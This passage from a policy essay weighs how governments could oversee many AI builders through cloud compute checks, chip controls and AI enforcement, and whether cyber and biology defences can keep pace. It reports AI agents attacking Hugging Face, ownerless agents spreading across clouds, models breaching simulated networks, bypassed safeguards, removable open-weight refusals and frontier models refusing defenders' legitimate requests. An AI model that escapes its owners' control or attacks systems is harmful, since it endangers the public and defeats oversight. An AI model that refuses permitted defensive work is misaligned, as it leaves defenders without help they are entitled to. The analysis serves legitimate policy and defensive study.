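A regulator could probably get to know 270 organisations but not 270,000. Like Toner, Hanson expects the controls to spread from specialised chips and data centres to other kinds of computer. He sees no clear line between AI and other software, and notes that agencies tend to expand their powers even when technology and public opinion stay the same. He therefore sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up regulating most software and hardware.

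The argument is strong, but the table probably exaggerates how quickly the number of builders will grow. Hanson's estimate is based on the cost of using AI, and most estimates suggest that the cost of training it falls more slowly. Many people who can afford a powerful system won't want one, and many others will rent one from the same few cloud companies. A regulator can find 10,000 customers of five companies much more easily than 10,000 people with their own machines. Regulators therefore have more time to act, but the number of builders will still grow.

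### Regulating only the frontier

The simplest response is to update the rules as the technology advances, so that they always cover the most powerful systems and stop covering older ones. The EU's AI Act allows this because the Commission can change the Act's compute threshold, although Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for updating it automatically.

Hanson accepts that regulating only the most powerful systems might make sense if the only danger is that those systems will escape control, because stronger systems might restrain weaker ones. But he points out that if regulation greatly limits the leaders, more and more followers will catch up and need regulating too.

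This is a problem for anyone who supports both pacing and frontier-only rules. Suppose the leaders normally advance just fast enough to keep ten actors at the frontier, while the cost of any fixed capability falls tenfold a year. If a law halved the leaders' speed and costs kept falling as before, the cost of reaching the frontier would fall about threefold a year, and roughly 300 actors could afford it after three years. In practice, costs would probably fall more slowly too, because followers learn from the leaders. Still, a government that paces the frontier should plan to oversee more developers each year.

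Frontier-only rules would also leave a lot of compute unmonitored. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. That share may grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. The frontier would then be easier to monitor, but these rules would still not address the misuse of older models.

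### Accepting a temporary delay

Controls that eventually fail might still be useful for a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a debate in which one suggestion was to pause only until governments had set up a regulator.

Hanson doubts that a pause would be short. He sees little reason to expect a breakthrough in controlling AI soon, and the rules could last as long as regulators kept expressing concern. He adds that people mostly learn to control things by working with them, so it would be hard to learn to control powerful AI while preventing anyone from building it.

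One of his readers replied that a delay could help even without a breakthrough, because AI companies in a hurry make careless mistakes. The reader attributes nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to such mistakes. That figure is a guess, but OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, which fits the argument.

Hanson's point about learning is much stronger against a long ban than against Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days, during which researchers could study the new model. A short delay for a particular purpose, such as repairing a monitoring system, seems easier to justify than one that lasts until everyone feels safe.

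### Watching the cloud providers

Cloud companies could do much of the monitoring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that they could keep records, verify what customers are doing, protect valuable models from theft and act against customers who break the rules. They already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use.

In one proposal that Ansari describes, a computing provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. The provider wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code. This would restrict freedom far less than searching private computers, and most customers would never come near the threshold.

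For the same reason, it would miss most small builders. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch huge numbers of ordinary customers. Providers also can't see what a customer does on other clouds or on privately owned machines. The five largest companies own 71% of AI compute, so monitoring every chip they own would still leave 29% unmonitored.

A provider may also compete with the customer it watches. xAI, for example, has agreed to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic. The law would have to stop providers from using what they learn about customers for their own benefit. An independent body should decide whether to cut off a customer, except in an emergency.

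The United States has moved away from this approach. A 2023 executive order required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. ChinaTalk notes that a separate customer-identity rule, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, had still not taken effect.

### Using AI for enforcement

If there are too many builders for human inspectors, AI could help look for them. Ansari reports that machine-learning programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, a provider that ran 100,000 jobs would still misclassify about 5,000. The result also comes from settings where nobody was trying to hide, and researchers haven't systematically tested the programs against people who are.

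AI could also compare customs records, company accounts and satellite images much faster than people can. The Malaysian discrepancy shows how useful such comparisons are. But AI can't analyse records that nobody has collected or that companies refuse to share. The figures that the cloud providers withheld from ChinaTalk would have been more useful than better software. Cheap analysis is also a danger to freedom, because the cost of human inspectors helps keep governments from watching everybody.

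### Enforcement across borders

Hanson thinks that even rules covering only frontier AI would in effect require a world government, because many nations would soon have to be subject to them. Existing global regulators can do little more than scold or nudge.

This is less urgent than it sounds because most AI chips are in two countries. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between them would cover roughly four fifths of it. If the same shares applied to the world's total at the end of 2025, the rest of the world still had the equivalent of 3.6 million H100s, about twice as much as OpenAI was using. But those chips are spread over many countries, and American companies own some of the data centres they are in.

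A country outside the agreement would also struggle to replace foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1% through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. Supplier countries could therefore limit chip sales to countries that cooperate or set up their own regulators, as David Manheim proposed in the debate on Astral Codex Ten. This would give suppliers a lot of influence without a world government, though the countries subject to that influence might resent it almost as much as they would resent a world government.

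This influence may not last. Ansari finds that the technologies that treaties need most, such as meters inside chips that record how much computing they do, are also the least developed. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the cost of a capability fell tenfold a year, it would be about 300,000 times cheaper after five and a half years. If it fell only threefold a year, it would still be about 400 times cheaper. The meters could still help to monitor the most advanced systems of that time, but probably not the capabilities that worry people now.

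### Agents without owners

All these methods lead to a person or company that can receive an order. A self-sovereign agent has no such person or company behind it. OpenAI could ultimately have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but there may be no single place to shut down self-sovereign agents. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects groups of them to combine models from different developers and run across dozens of cloud companies, possibly in several countries. Each company would see only a small part of the group, and closing one account would leave the rest running.

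The need for compute still limits AI builders. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a capable language model needs chips and electricity for as long as it operates. Ball calls this need for compute the only intrinsic barrier to unlimited replication. Running 10,000 agents continuously at $1 an hour each would cost about $88 million a year. Someone has to receive that money, and a cloud provider that checks its customers' identities can ask who is paying.

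The cost barrier falls as AI becomes cheaper to run. If running costs fell tenfold a year, the same 10,000 agents would cost about $88,000 a year after three years, which a small online business could earn. Agents could also avoid the cost by hijacking machines, so cloud companies and other owners need to secure theirs. Identity checks on large purchases of compute would be most useful in the next few years, while a large group of agents still has to spend enough for a provider to notice.

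## Can defenders keep up when many people can build powerful AI?

Governments won't find everyone who builds powerful AI, so safety depends heavily on whether everyone else can withstand what undetected builders make. The answer differs by type of attack. There is now a lot of evidence on hacking, but only one large experiment has tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work behind a biological attack.

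### What favours attack or defence

Timing matters most when attackers and defenders can use the same model. A company that searches its own code before attackers get the model can remove flaws they would have found. If both get it on the same day, the company has to write a fix, and its customers have to install it, before anyone exploits the flaw.

Defenders have to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. But one fix can protect everyone who uses a program.

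If both sides start looking for a flaw on the same day, the danger to a particular organisation is roughly:

days exposed = days to write the fix + days to install it − days attackers need to find the flaw

For example, if a fix takes 14 days to write, a hospital takes 60 days to install it and attackers need 30 days to find the flaw, the hospital is exposed for 44 days. An AI system that wrote the fix in one day would only reduce this to 31 days. If the hospital installed the fix within two days, it wouldn't be exposed, even if the fix still took 14 days to write. A published fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, so late installers may be in more danger after the fix is published than before.

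### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI can break into them without human help. One network, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

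In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder network.

| Network | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
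| Cooling Tower (also undefended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and didn't deliberately include a vulnerability. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and the median successful run cost $168. At that price, an attacker could make 1,000 similar attempts for $168,000. A defender could test its own network at the same price, but would then have to fix any vulnerabilities it found.

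The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards and no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let them start with more access than AISI had intended, though without login credentials.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore doesn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He infers this from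 the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, and nobody has measured what share of networks is vulnerable.

Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller but still large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

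OpenAI said in August, before it released Astra, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The Zero Energy runs look a lot like the second case, except that the network was simulated and had no active defenders. The July attack on Hugging Face had already shown that agents can breach a real company.

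### How long until anyone can download them?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of these models private. The time defenders have to prepare, called the adaptation buffer, depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On short hacking tasks, the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older, but on the simulated networks it matched only a closed model nearly seven months older.

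If the lag stays in that range, open-weight models comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, will appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects them sometime in 2027.

Open models could take longer to catch up. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether they will match the unusually large improvements that began with Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the newer GLM-5.3 is still more than half a year behind. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

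Hackers' use of AI is harder to measure. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account. The AI use that the NCSC observed did not make any new class of attack possible. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, officials still hadn't seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

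However, the NCSC's reporting year ended just before Astra's release. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a more convincing phishing email to an autonomous break-in, so these cases don't yet show that attackers can do what the models did in Zero Energy.

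### How quickly people repair the flaws

The best public data comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Mythos model. Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. By 22 May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

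The low number wasn't surprising, because the project was only six weeks old and maintainers by convention get 90 days. But the backlog was still large months later. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public records nearly five months after the launch. Only about 10% of the 26,153 possible flaws had reached a maintainer. One record listed 202 flaws as fixed, while another listed 421.

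At that rate, Anthropic would need more than four years to report them all. If AISI's estimate of the lag is right, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos long before then.

These figures overstate the danger, because many of the findings are minor or wrong. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, and only one was a real security flaw. False alarms also take time away from fixing real flaws.

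It is difficult to check how many dangerous flaws remain. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that different searchers find some of the same flaws. The overlap helps defenders because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used, but it also means that attackers may find a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

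Organisations with paid engineers are much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October. Aspen Digital's finding that AI had sped up finding flaws but not fixing them is therefore too pessimistic for well-staffed projects.

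Defenders also have to install fixes quickly. Even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had a fix the victim hadn't installed in time, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The NCSC now tells organisations to repair weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours. That is reasonable advice for a bank, but a small hospital may depend on equipment that must be taken out of service to be updated.

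The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. Britain plans to build an automated national cyber defence system over five years, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The most exposed organisations could therefore face several generations of open-weight models before the system is complete.

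### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, AI models exceed the institute's expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended written questions about chemistry and biology. But a person can have good instructions and still fail in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices in practice. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

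The participants worked alone over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial mainly measured how many completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

Nine successes are very little evidence. Even ten successes in the AI group and five in the other group would not have been a statistically significant difference, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

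Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. People with AI tended to get further before they failed, and they completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

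The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make virus production easy for beginners working alone, but it doesn't settle what later models can do. AI didn't help more partly because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models may not make these mistakes. A real attacker might also have training, colleagues or more than eight weeks. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build.

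Another concern is that AI could help an experienced biologist create something more dangerous than nature has produced. The trial didn't test this. Fist and Khan cite research in which AI models designed viral genomes that worked.

### Why physical defences take years

Fist and Khan think biology may favour attackers because defences such as protective equipment might not be ready in time. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but somebody has to manufacture an air filter, deliver it and install it in a building. If a country has 200,000 schools, hospitals and large offices, and its contractors can refit 20,000 a year, the work will take ten years. Starting with hospitals and crowded buildings would bring much of the benefit sooner, but probably not within seven months.

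Screening orders for synthetic DNA is quicker because it relies mostly on software. But governments still have to pass laws, suppliers have to check who their customers are, and inspectors have to test whether the checks work. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so a country that is slow to require screening can weaken protection everywhere else. Screening for known dangerous sequences may also miss a new design.

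Because new laws and building work take so long, governments have to start on them well before tests show that a model is dangerous.

### When users can change the model

A company that keeps its model's weights private can improve its safeguards after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in the company's own tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's refusal rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915^20). But OpenAI can detect repeated attempts and make the model stricter for that user.

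Nobody can do this for a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer, and AISI points out that users can often easily undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The safeguards on the open models AISI tested barely hindered its work. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop the model from helping with offensive cyber operations.

AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so someone who fine-tuned one for hacking might get better results. Automated AI development could make this easier, since agents can already do some of the fine-tuning. This is an inference, because AISI didn't measure how much a determined builder would gain.

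Defenders also benefit from this freedom. A hospital could keep its code private, fine-tune a model on its own old software, and avoid unhelpful refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found that frontier models refused a large share of their requests, and that OpenAI tried to address this with a special version for vetted users.

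Open models are cheap for both attackers and defenders. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude model whose performance it matched. Attackers can use a cheaper model immediately, but defenders also have to pay people to test and install fixes.

### Where the buffer is long enough

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, the evidence so far supports different judgements for different capabilities:

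| Capability | Is that enough time? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software with paid engineers | Probably, if users install updates quickly | How long serious flaws stay open on users' machines |
| Finding flaws in software that volunteers maintain | Not at the repair rates seen in 2026 | How many of the unreported findings are dangerous |
| Breaking into company networks | Perhaps for organisations with good security teams; probably not for those with old, unmonitored systems | Tests against active defenders |
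| Helping beginners with laboratory work | Unclear | A larger trial with current models |
| Designing new pathogens | No, unless physical defences are already in place | How well DNA screening detects new designs |

The cyber judgements could change soon. AISI plans to test models on a new version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, which would show how much the setup error mattered. It also plans to add active defences to its tests. Software companies could provide the missing figures on repair by publishing how many of their customers have installed the fix for a serious flaw after a day, a week and a month.

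A better biology trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. They would also need to publish faster. The first trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. In six months, an open-weight model might catch up with the closed models the researchers tested.
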